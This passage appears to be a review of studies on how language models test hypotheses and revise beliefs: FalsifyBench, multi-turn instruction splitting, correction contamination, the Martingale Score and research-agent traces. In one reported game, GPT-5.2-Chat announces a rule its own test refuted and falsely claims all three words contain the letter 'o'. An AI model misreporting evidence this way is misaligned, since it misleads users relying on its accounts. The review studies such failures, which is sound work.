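A better check is whether the habit carries over to a different task. In the Blicket test, devised by psychologists for children, the player puts objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on and how they combine. Training on the number task raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on this test from 57% to 77%, although the Think-in-Opposites prompt raised it to 86% without training. After the same training, Qwen3-8B's success rate went from 32% to 34%, which could be chance.

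On competition maths, the researchers told the model whenever its answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times. Training on the number task raised Qwen3-8B's final score from 33% to 60% on the 2025 AIME problems and from 30% to 40% on a harder set, both statistically significant gains. Qwen3-32B's gains of 7 and 2 points were not significant. Each model therefore clearly benefited on only one of the two new tasks, and that task was different for each model. The maths result is also only loosely connected to negative testing, because a model that varied its attempts more would be more likely to get one of six right, whether or not it had learned to look for evidence against its own answer.

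### Games where the first guess is too narrow

Bertolazzi and colleagues designed FalsifyBench so that negative tests would usually be necessary. One copy of a model, the player, sees three words that share a hidden property and proposes three more at a time. A second copy, the oracle, answers whether all three fit. The player can also guess the property and learn whether the guess is right. It has 20 turns in total. The opening words all come from a narrow category within the true one, so that the player's first guess is likely to be too narrow.

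In one of the 100 games, the opening words were "thermoreceptor", "lateral line" and "third eye", and the hidden property was being a body part. GPT-5.2-Chat assumed the words had to be sense organs. It tried other sense organs, which fitted, and on the fourth turn it wrongly guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors". It then tried "heart", "kidney" and "lung", which also fitted, and gave the right answer on its seventh turn.

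Twelve models played all 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of them and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. The best instruction-tuned model (Bertolazzi and colleagues' term for a model without extended reasoning) was DeepSeek-V3.1, which won 41%. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-Nano, won 21% and 12%, less than any instruction-tuned model.

Models that used a larger share of positive tests tended to win fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across the twelve models. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the instruction-tuned models. The pattern also held within models. For example, GPT-5.2-Chat's share was 20% in the games it won and 50% in those it lost. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games, which implies that a typical player's chance of winning falls from about 88% when no tests are positive to 10% when every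 test is.

This relationship may overstate the effect of the strategy. Games about man-made objects were by far the hardest, and in them players most often tested examples they expected to fit their hypothesis. The statistical model controlled for which language model was playing but not for the hidden category, so some of the apparent effect may come from the difficulty of these games.

Mistakes by the oracle could also have affected the results. Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear effect of such mistakes on winning, but they checked only one test and one guess per game. Most oracles were right 85% to 95% of the time. An oracle that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in a game with ten tests, so many of the games they counted as free of errors probably weren't.

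### Which guesses the tests refuted

To see whether negative tests were the right choice on each turn, Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini classify how each hypothesis related to the hidden category. For almost all models, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the tests, as the design intended. The share of tests that refuted the current hypothesis ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, and had a correlation of −0.94 with the share of positive tests. A strong correlation was likely from the start, since a positive test can't refute a hypothesis that is too narrow.

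Refuting hypotheses was also not enough to win. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest refutation rate, and only 24% of its tests were positive, one of the lowest shares, yet GPT-5.2-Chat won more games. After refuting a hypothesis, a player still has to think of a better one. In lost games, models more often tested hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the target category, including some things outside it and leaving out some things inside it. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the difference was 27 percentage points.

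GPT-5.2-Chat lost one game in which nine of its 14 tests counted as negative. The opening words were "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid", and the hidden category was artefacts. By the tenth turn, it had learned that gears and springs fitted, while rocks, trees and rivers did not. It guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", which was close but too narrow. Instead of broadening that guess, it hypothesised that the words contained the letter "o" and tested "chair", "car" and "computer". All three fitted the hidden category, but only "computer" has an "o", so the answer refuted the hypothesis, as "relay" already had. The model still announced it as the rule, claiming that all three words contained the letter.

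This test counted as negative, though the model apparently treated it as positive. The oracle classified the tests, and each model was its own oracle, so the shares of positive tests also depend on how accurately each model classified its own play.

Hypotheses about spelling, syllables and similar features appeared in 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost and 98% of those lost by GLM-5, another strong model. Bertolazzi and colleagues associate these hypotheses with failure. But a lost game usually runs for the full 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat's wins took 5.6 turns on average, so a model has many more chances to mention spelling in a lost game. A model may also propose spelling hypotheses because it has no better ones left, which would make them a result of the failure rather than its cause.

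### Whether reasoning models test more negatively

The two studies' results seem to conflict on reasoning models. In FalsifyBench, the most successful reasoning models used far fewer positive tests than the instruction-tuned models. In the number task, thinking raised each Qwen3 model's share of positive tests by 13 to 26 percentage points.

Using a ratio in one study and a share in the other doesn't explain this, because a higher ratio of negative to positive tests always means a lower share of positive ones. But the studies also defined a positive test differently. Jhaveri and colleagues translated each guess into computer code and checked whether the triple fitted it, while Bertolazzi and colleagues had the oracle judge what the player was trying to do. Jhaveri and colleagues also pooled all the tests, so episodes that ended in failure, with 45 tests each, had the most weight, while Bertolazzi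 and colleagues gave each game equal weight.

The rules of the two games may have had a larger effect. A FalsifyBench player that guesses wrong is told so, which gives it a reason to test cases that its guess rules out. In the number task, a model never gets this feedback and has to propose triples for 45 turns even if it is sure of its answer. A reasoning model that became confident in a wrong rule might fill the remaining turns with triples that fit that rule.

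The studies also compared different things. Jhaveri and colleagues switched thinking on and off in the same model, which is the better test of what reasoning does. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared separate models that also differed in size, training and developer. Their results show that some recent reasoning models use negative tests most of the time, but not that reasoning is the cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the number task, also used positive tests less often than the other five models with thinking. It would help to run FalsifyBench on a single model with reasoning switched on and off.

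### Whether models already know the task

The 2-4-6 task appears in many psychology texts, so language models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. A model given the original version could therefore answer "increasing order" without testing anything. Jhaveri and colleagues avoided this by changing the rules and the starting triples, and Bertolazzi and colleagues used words instead of numbers partly for the same reason.

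Neither change hides the structure of the game. A model could still recognise the three examples, hidden rule and yes-or-no answers, and follow the usual advice to look for counterexamples. It would then test negatively in this game but might not when debugging a program, which doesn't resemble Wason's task. Any such recognition had little effect in the number task, where the models still made mostly positive tests even though the prompt followed Wason's instructions closely. Such an effect is harder to rule out for GPT-5.2-Chat, whose tests in FalsifyBench were mostly negative.

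## Keeping an interpretation after it has been contradicted

A negative test is only useful if the system gives up its hypothesis when the result contradicts it. GPT-5.2-Chat kept its rule about the letter "o" after its own test had refuted it. Similarly, in ordinary conversations, a model's next answer sometimes still reflects its old reading after a user corrects it.

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to polish a memo "for tomorrow's review". The model assumes the review is a board meeting and writes for executives. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a rollout failed. The model adds root causes, but the new draft still plays down the failure.

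The model may have lost track of the correction, registered it without changing the draft enough, or considered it and rejected it. Two tests can help tell these causes apart. The first is asking the model who the memo is for. If it answers "the board", it has lost track of the correction. The second is putting the same information into a new conversation, without the draft. If the model now writes a good memo for engineers, its earlier draft was probably interfering. If it still writes for the board, it favors that reading even without the draft.

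Rejecting the correction would make little sense here, because the user knows who will read the memo. But a model can be right to reject a correction on a matter of fact. If the user insists that the rollout succeeded but the attached logs show that it failed, the model should stick to the logs unless the user supplies better evidence, such as corrected logs. The first test is also imperfect, since a model may recall a correction when asked but overlook it while writing a long document.

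### Splitting an instruction over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into small pieces. In one, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the user wants to know how long he will need to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and then reveals at most one more fact per turn. A model that has been told only the hourly rate and the target may answer "three hours". Once it is told that 2 melt every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour, it should change its answer to $60/(20-8)=5$ hours.

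GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece of the instruction to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a right answer or the pieces ran out. Laban and colleagues also tested the original instruction and a version that listed all the pieces in one message, to check whether splitting the instruction had lost any information. They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each form. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

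| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

On average, the models kept 95% of their original score when the pieces came in one message and 61% when they came over several turns. The reported 39% drop is therefore relative to the original score, not a drop of 39 percentage points. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

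Laban and colleagues divide the loss into ability and reliability. If $S$ is the set of ten scores for one instruction, they define

$$\text{aptitude}=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad \text{unreliability}=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, so they conclude that the models mainly became less reliable.

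This conclusion partly follows from the definitions. Suppose a model solves a maths problem in all ten runs with the original instruction but in only three of ten when the instruction is split. Its aptitude is 100 both times, because its best runs still succeed, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. On the four tasks scored as either right or wrong, a large drop in the average score can therefore leave aptitude unchanged. Still, the result shows that models could often reach the right answer from the split instruction, so the course of the conversation must have mattered. Random word choice doesn't explain all of the variation, because with temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 with the split instruction, compared with 2.8 with the original.

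### Whether early answers do the damage

In the coding and maths conversations, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. The models could answer again once they had all the facts, so the low scores suggest that their early answers influenced the later ones. But the two groups of conversations used different instructions, and some problems that lead models to answer early may also be harder to solve.

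Even when the final program was correct, it was 27% longer on average than correct programs written from the original instruction. This is what we would expect if models add to their earlier attempts instead of starting again, although a longer program isn't necessarily worse.

Laban and colleagues also added a last turn that repeated every piece of the instruction. If the models had only forgotten some pieces, this should have restored the score they got when all the pieces came in one message. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 without the reminder, 76.6 with it and 90.9 with a single message, while GPT-4o-mini scored 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4. The reminder closed about half of the gap, so forgetting can explain at most that half. It may explain less, because the reminder also gave the model another attempt and may have prompted it to start afresh. The rest of the gap remained even though the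 latest message contained the full instruction, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering the scores.

Models neglect some earlier information. In the summary task, where the user supplied new documents at each turn, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary referred to documents from the eighth turn, compared with 8% for documents from the second or third.

### Results on newer models

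Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison on five models. Splitting the instructions lowered scores by an average of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Laban and colleagues' results for GPT-4o imply a loss of about 28 points, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. Within the newer study, the two most recent models lost less than GPT-4o, but their losses were still large.

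Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' earlier replies caused the loss. They kept the user's messages, replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. This is close to the new-conversation test, since the model no longer sees its earlier drafts. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting. On 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original reply had almost the same effect as using it once (6.8 and 6.9 points), so the benefit did not come from shortening the conversation.

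The small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that involve calling software tools and lowered them by 13.3 points on coding tasks, presumably because earlier code contains useful work as well as mistaken assumptions. On tasks graded as right or wrong, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these answers would probably have changed on a second run even if nothing had been removed. Li and colleagues repeated 60 replacements of single replies, chosen for their large effects, and only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

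In real conversations too, a model's earlier replies can help or harm its later answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied chat logs in which users had asked for help with maths, coding, writing and other subjects. In one, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", which is a similar method. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code that introduced a bug. With the earlier reply removed, it wrote correct code. Across four models, including GPT-5.2, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers at least as good as keeping the full text, while removing the replies altogether made the answers slightly worse. About 36% of the later requests could be answered without any of the earlier conversation, which partly explains why shortening or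 removing the replies did little harm.

The loss has other possible explanations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a gap between what users intend and how models interpret them, not to a lack of capability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can recover most of the loss, using only the model's own single-message behaviour as a guide to correct answers. The training also teaches models to hold back in intermediate turns when information is missing. Both results suggest that models have the ability, but neither shows how much of the loss comes from keeping an early answer.

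### When the user corrects a misreading

When an instruction is split up, the later parts seldom contradict anything the user has said. The detail that some snowballs melt contradicts only the model's assumption that none would. Lin and colleagues tested explicit corrections on 290 generated writing, planning and coding tasks. Each task began with an ambiguous request, and a later message made clear which reading was right.

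They describe the failure as early posterior collapse. If $z^-$ is the old reading, $D$ the conversation so far and $c$ the correction, a good reasoner should end up with

$$p(z^-\mid D,c)\approx 0$$

A model whose posterior has collapsed behaves as if $z^-$ were certain while other readings are still plausible, and this old reading continues to shape its answer after the correction. An observer infers this probability from the model's behaviour; Lin and colleagues did not measure it inside the model.

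The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash satisfied the clarified request when they received the same information in different orders.

| Order | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 54.2 | 62.3 |
| Clarified first | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Ambiguous first | 42.8 | 45.7 |

To check whether the old reading was responsible, Lin and colleagues scored contamination, meaning traces of that reading in the final answer. These could be leftover words, an unsuitable tone, or a function that still expects the wrong kind of input. They suggest a formula in which $\phi(y,z)$ is how strongly an answer $y$ supports a reading $z$, and $z^+$ is the right reading:

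$$C=\max\big(0,\ \phi(y,z^-)-\phi(y,z^+)\big)$$

By this formula, the memo's second draft might score zero, because its root causes fit the engineers' meeting better than its tone fits the board. In practice, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge how much of the old reading remained. The scores can exceed 1, so they are not percentages.

| Task | Success (%) | Contamination | Acknowledged correction (%) | Revised answer (%) |
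|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3 | 0.125 | 84.0 | 94.3 |
| Planning | 37.5 | 0.141 | 96.4 | 93.3 |
| Coding | 24.4 | 0.256 | 93.5 | 86.4 |

Contamination was about twice as high in coding as in writing. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption in a program affects its interfaces and data structures, which are harder to change than a sentence. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that earlier code also helps, since a model that builds on its old program keeps both its useful parts and its mistakes. But the coding tasks were also the hardest, and difficulty alone might have made the answers messier.

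The last two columns come from a separate experiment and bear on whether the models forgot the correction. In coding, 93.5% of the answers acknowledged the correction and only 86.4% revised, so at least 7% must have acknowledged it without acting on it. That share is small. The models succeeded on only 24% of the coding tasks, so most of their failures probably had causes other than ignoring the correction. If contamination were the main reason for the lower success, it should also have risen consistently when the ambiguous request came first, but it did not.

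Common ways of keeping track of a conversation did not remove the contamination. Replacing the history with a summary raised success from 43.2% to 48.7% but raised contamination from 0.177 to 0.228. In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries presented an unresolved question as settled. Asking the model to list several readings raised contamination to 1.029, perhaps because the model then wrote an answer that covered all of them.

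Two remedies seemed to work better. In the rollback test, the researchers followed the correction with an instruction to discard earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. The success rates would fit 7 and 11 successes in 40 trials, a difference that could easily be chance. The two-phase policy makes the model resolve the ambiguity before it starts the task and then write from the clarified request. Commitment to a wrong reading fell from 40% to zero, and contamination fell from 1.20 to zero. The drop in commitment was almost guaranteed, since a model that has to ask before answering has little opportunity to commit. Asking alone left contamination at 0.40, so writing from the clarified request may have helped too. All of Lin and colleagues' intervention tests used only about 200 trials in total, and the researchers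 regard them as checks on the mechanism, not as a general solution.

The study also covers only two models, both from the same family, and one of them served as the judge. If the judge has the same weaknesses as the tested models, it may overlook the same traces of a contradicted interpretation that they do.

Recency, a tendency to give more weight to the latest text, could also explain the order effect. In its simplest form it predicts the opposite result, because the correction comes last when the ambiguous request comes first. But a model that gave too much weight to the correction might neglect details of the original request. This may explain some of Flash's loss, since the share of explicit constraints its answers met fell from 75.7% to 71.8%, while Pro's share was almost the same in both orders (74.2% and 74.1%). Li and colleagues' method could separate the two explanations. If replacing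 the model's first answer with "Acknowledged" removed the order effect, the early answer would be the cause.

### Predicting the next change of belief

For memos and programs, the user can say which interpretation is right. On an open question, such as whether a bill will pass, a model may have good reasons to keep its view, and a single case isn't enough to tell whether it does. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looks for a pattern across many questions.

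Their measure rests on a property of Bayes' rule. Before a piece of evidence arrives, a Bayesian's expected posterior equals the prior:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H\mid e)=\sum_e P(e\mid H)\,P(H)=P(H)$$

because the probabilities of all the possible observations $e$, given $H$, add up to 1. Someone who has drawn one orange bead from the 85:15 urns gives the mostly orange urn a probability of 0.85. The next bead has a 74.5% chance of being orange, which would raise this to 0.97, and a 25.5% chance of being black, which would lower it to 0.5. The average is

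$$0.745\times0.97+0.255\times0.5\approx0.85$$

If the person could predict that the next bead would raise the probability on average, they should already have raised it, so the current probability should equal the average of what it could be after the next bead. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Let $b$ be the belief before a step of reasoning and $\Delta b$ the change that follows. The property says that $E[\Delta b\mid b]=0$ for every $b$, so the two have no covariance, and a straight line fitted to $\Delta b$ against $b$ should have a slope of zero. The Martingale Score is the measured slope:

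$$M=\frac{\sum_i(\Delta b_i-\overline{\Delta b})(b_i-\bar b)}{\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}$$

Suppose a model starts with beliefs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four questions and ends with 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.1, which average zero, and the starting beliefs average 0.5. The score is

$$M=\frac{0.03+0.005+0.005+0.03}{0.09+0.01+0.01+0.09}=\frac{0.07}{0.20}=0.35$$

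Each belief has moved further in the direction it already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score would mean that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

The study tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. A judge, GPT-4o, read each chain of thought and estimated the probability of "yes" after every step. The table gives the score per step when the models had no special instructions.

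| Model | Forecasting | Opinions | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

A score of 0.1 means that if one belief starts 0.2 higher than another, it tends to rise by 0.02 more in the next step. These differences can add up over a long chain of thought. Including the runs with special instructions, 51 of the 54 scores for chains of thought were positive. When two copies of a model debated each other about forecasting questions, most scores were slightly negative and none was statistically significant.

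Telling the models to argue only for their existing belief should increase entrenchment. On forecasting questions, it doubled the average score from 0.031 to 0.062, while telling them to consider that they might be wrong lowered it to 0.018. On paper acceptance, however, three of the six models had negative scores when told to argue only for their existing belief, which is unexpected if the score measures entrenchment.

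### Whether the first statements were just too cautious

Unbiased reasoning can also produce a positive score. The martingale property holds on average only if the evidence turns up as often as the prior implies. If a model's initial probability estimates are too close to 0.5, unbiased reasoning will tend to move them toward 0 or 1, which makes the score positive.

In the worked example, suppose that the events first given probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 happen 10%, 35%, 65% and 90% of the time. The final beliefs are then exactly right. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), improves from 0.165 to 0.159. If the events instead happen 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, the first beliefs were right and the Brier score worsens from 0.200 to 0.206. The Martingale Score is 0.35 in both cases.

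He et al. found that forecasting set-ups with larger Martingale Scores had worse Brier scores. For chains of thought, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always answering 0.5, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with a Brier score above 0.25. This counts against the most favourable explanation, that the reasoning merely corrected cautious first statements. If it had, the final forecasts would be well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability $p$ happen a share $p$ of the time. Their expected Brier score would be the average of $p(1-p)$, which can never exceed 0.25.

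The forecasts may have been even worse before the reasoning, so the reasoning did not necessarily make them worse. On average, beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth, as we would expect if the first statements were too cautious. But a model could also improve by sometimes changing its mind correctly while still overvaluing arguments for its first view. The link with accuracy comes from comparing different models and instructions, so a weaker forecaster might score worse on both measures for an unrelated reason. He and colleagues did not establish the link for paper acceptance, and they attribute this to noisy acceptance decisions.

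The score may also reflect the judge's caution instead of the model's. The instructions told the judge to report its own assessment as an independent observer, starting before it had read any of the reasoning. If a model argued for one side throughout, the judge might become more confident step by step even though the model had been certain from the first sentence. Other judges' estimates correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but this would not reveal the problem if the arguments gradually persuaded all of them. Random errors in the judge's estimates can't explain the positive scores. They bias the score downwards, because a starting belief that is too high by accident tends to be followed by a fall.

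The accuracy data don't show how much of a positive Martingale Score comes from caution. Comparing the initial probabilities with the outcomes would show whether they were too close to 0.5. Reporting each set-up's Brier score before and after reasoning would show whether the set-ups with high Martingale Scores became less accurate.

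## How research agents use evidence against their hypotheses

A research agent runs its own experiments, so it has to choose the evidence as well as interpret it. Players of the number and word games did this too, but they could win only by finding the rule. In research, an agent can get a good result with a wrong explanation, so the result alone can't show whether the agent gave up hypotheses that its experiments had contradicted.

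### Turning an agent's record into a graph

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching what happened.

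The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn a sample of the agents' written records, or traces, into graphs. It labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, a commitment or a final answer, and drew arrows between related steps. Suppose an agent writes that a solution may contain silver, adds chloride and sees no precipitate. Silver would have produced a white precipitate, so an arrow marked "contradicts" should lead from the evidence to the hypothesis. If the agent then proposes copper instead, another arrow marks the update. If it measures the acidity and never mentions the missing precipitate, no arrow leaves the evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues call this evidence non-uptake.

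Unused evidence appeared in 68% of traces, an untested hypothesis in 53%, and a revision prompted by a refutation in 26%. The table shows how often some of these patterns appeared for each model.

| Pattern in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-OSS-120B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused evidence | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Untested hypothesis | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Revision after a refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |
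| Contradiction left unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |

The 68% is the share of traces with unused evidence, and a single unused result seems to be enough for a trace to count. If each result had a 5% chance of going unused, 23% of traces with five results would count, and 79% of traces with thirty. Every tool output also counted as evidence, even a message confirming that a file had been copied. This may explain why the rate was higher for routine workflows (82%) than for tasks that required hypotheses (60%), and why Claude, which tended to make the most tool calls, had the most traces with unused evidence even though it performed best and revised most often.

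The 26% is also a share of all traces, including those where the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three out of four refutations. Of Claude's traces, 41% contained a revision after a refutation and 23% contained an unresolved contradiction. A trace can contain both, so these figures don't give a rate of revision, but they don't suggest that Claude hardly ever responded to contrary evidence.

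### Whether a missing update means missing reasoning

Three experts checked the annotations on 25 of the 626 sampled traces and agreed with 95.7% of them. The experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.067. Kappa can be low when reviewers approve nearly everything, as they did here, and a version that adjusts for this was 0.853.

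A more serious problem is that the experts apparently checked only the labels and arrows that Claude had produced, while evidence counts as unused when an arrow is missing. Claude was told to leave out an arrow when in doubt. It also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily have missed a result that the agent used much later. Both would make evidence look unused. The paper's appendix is also inconsistent about how often revision follows a refutation. Its text gives 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, while its table gives 41% and 21%.

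Even a perfect annotator could find only the updates that an agent wrote down. An agent that sees no precipitate and starts testing for copper has probably ruled out silver, whether or not it says so. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, showed how much the written record depends on what the agent has to write. They asked agents built on GPT-5.5 to explain which crystal structures a simulation favoured for different compounds. In three runs, an ordinary planning agent never wrote an explicit update of its beliefs. Another agent had to enter each hypothesis in a registry with a probability, which it could change only by attaching evidence. This agent updated its beliefs regularly, for example lowering the probability of one hypothesis about electrons from 0.50 to 0.14, and then that of its replacement from 0.58 to 0.18.

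The same model produced many visible updates or none depending on the set-up, so a trace without them is only weak evidence that the agent didn't reconsider. Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the two agents' steps rather than the accuracy of their conclusions, so the registry may not have improved the reasoning.

The agent never overturned a hypothesis whose starting probability in the registry was above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that these hypotheses may have deserved their high probabilities, or that the agent may not have tested them severely enough. The first explanation is plausible for many of them, because the agent gave its highest starting probabilities to hypotheses it had built from earlier ones, and it could build only on earlier hypotheses that already had some evidence.

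### Repairing a system without finding the fault

Researchers can check whether an agent finds an explanation they already know to be right, rather than rely on what the agent writes. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built artificial organisms for this purpose. Each had 20 invented genes that raised or lowered one another's activity, three outside signals, and three measurable traits. A single hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, pushed at least one trait out of its healthy range.

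An agent had 31 experiments in which it could block, raise or lower genes, or switch on signals, and see how the traits changed. It had to name the fault before it could test a repair, so it couldn't find a repair by trial and error and infer the diagnosis from it. The table gives scores on 20 systems of medium difficulty. The repair score is the share of abnormal traits that returned to normal, and the diagnosis score gives half credit for naming the right gene but the wrong type of fault.

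| Model | Repair (%) | Diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 7.5 |

Agents can be expected to score somewhat higher on repair than on diagnosis, because several repairs may work but only one diagnosis is right. Suppose gene A is stuck high and drives gene B, which raises a trait. Blocking B brings the trait back to normal, so an agent that wrongly blames B can still repair the system. A simple program that blocked each gene once and added up the effects scored 70% on repair and 10% on diagnosis.

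### Narrowing down the cause

Gogleva and colleagues looked for the cause in 420 sessions, in which each of the seven models investigated 60 systems. They first checked whether the agents had run too few experiments. Models found the exact fault in 26% of the sessions where they ran more experiments than their own median, and in 29% of their other sessions. A shortage of experiments therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem. This doesn't prove that extra experiments are useless, because agents may run more of them when a system is confusing.

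Most of the systems could be diagnosed. The researchers simulated every possible fault and experiment. In 14 systems, only the true fault fitted the abnormal traits that the agent saw at the start. In 39, other faults also fitted, but the available experiments could rule them out. In the remaining seven, no experiment could rule out every other fault. The agents' accuracy was about the same in the first group (0.31) as in the second (0.30). They often failed to identify the fault even when only one fitted, so their difficulty was not only in choosing between faults that looked alike.

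An experiment is discriminating if its result would differ depending on which of the competing hypotheses is true. Let $y_k(a,h)$ be the value of trait $k$ after experiment $a$ if the fault is $h$. Gogleva and colleagues counted an experiment as discriminating between the true fault $h$ and a rival $h'$ if

$$\max_k\,|y_k(a,h)-y_k(a,h')|>0.10$$

In the 43 systems with at least one rival hypothesis that could be ruled out, 24.1% of the agents' experiments were discriminating, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random. The researchers interpret this weak preference as something like confirmation bias. But the agents could not see the wiring that determined which experiments were discriminating, so they may have been trying to choose such experiments without being able to identify them.

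In 91% of sessions, the agents came across at least one result that discriminated between rival hypotheses before they gave a diagnosis, but they found the fault in only 30% of those sessions. Ten random experiments would include a discriminating one about 88% of the time, so the 91% is little evidence of skill in choosing experiments. It also overstates how often an agent had enough evidence to rule out every rival, because 15 of the 39 systems with resolvable rivals needed a separate experiment for each one.

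In one session, an agent kept a wrong hypothesis when the evidence against it was weak. It tested a gene called G008 in three ways, and each result fitted the true fault slightly better than a fault in G008. After 14 more experiments it still blamed G008, and then it repaired the system. None of its single-gene experiments before the diagnosis reached the 0.10 threshold for telling the two faults apart. The first decisive result came after the diagnosis, when a trait measured 0.60 instead of the 0.79 that a fault in G008 would have produced.

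Agents that had pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down identified the fault 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had pushed it in only one direction. Comparing the effects of both changes may make the evidence easier to interpret. Agents may also test a gene both ways because they already suspect it, as Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the difference may come from faulty signals too, which agents could switch on but not off.

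### Supplying and withholding the predictions

Gogleva and colleagues tested the models on separate parts of the problem to find where the reasoning broke down. In the simplest test, a model saw the result of one experiment, two candidate faults and the value expected under each. When the result distinguished between the two faults, six of the seven models always chose correctly, and DeepSeek V3 chose correctly 97% of the time.

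The researchers then told the models that one of the two candidates was their current hypothesis. When the result contradicted that hypothesis, the models switched to the other in 94% to 100% of cases. They also switched in 5 to 13 of 43 cases where the result could not separate the two. With the comparison laid out for them, the models were more likely to switch without good reason than to keep a refuted hypothesis.

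In each of the hardest tests, a model read the full log of an earlier investigation. The 43 logs had a median of 22 experiments, and 42 of them came from Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often each model found the fault when given two candidate faults and their predictions for every experiment, only the candidates, or neither. The last column shows how often it found the exact fault when it investigated the same systems itself.

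| Model | Candidates and predictions (%) | Candidates only (%) | Log only (%) | Own investigation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
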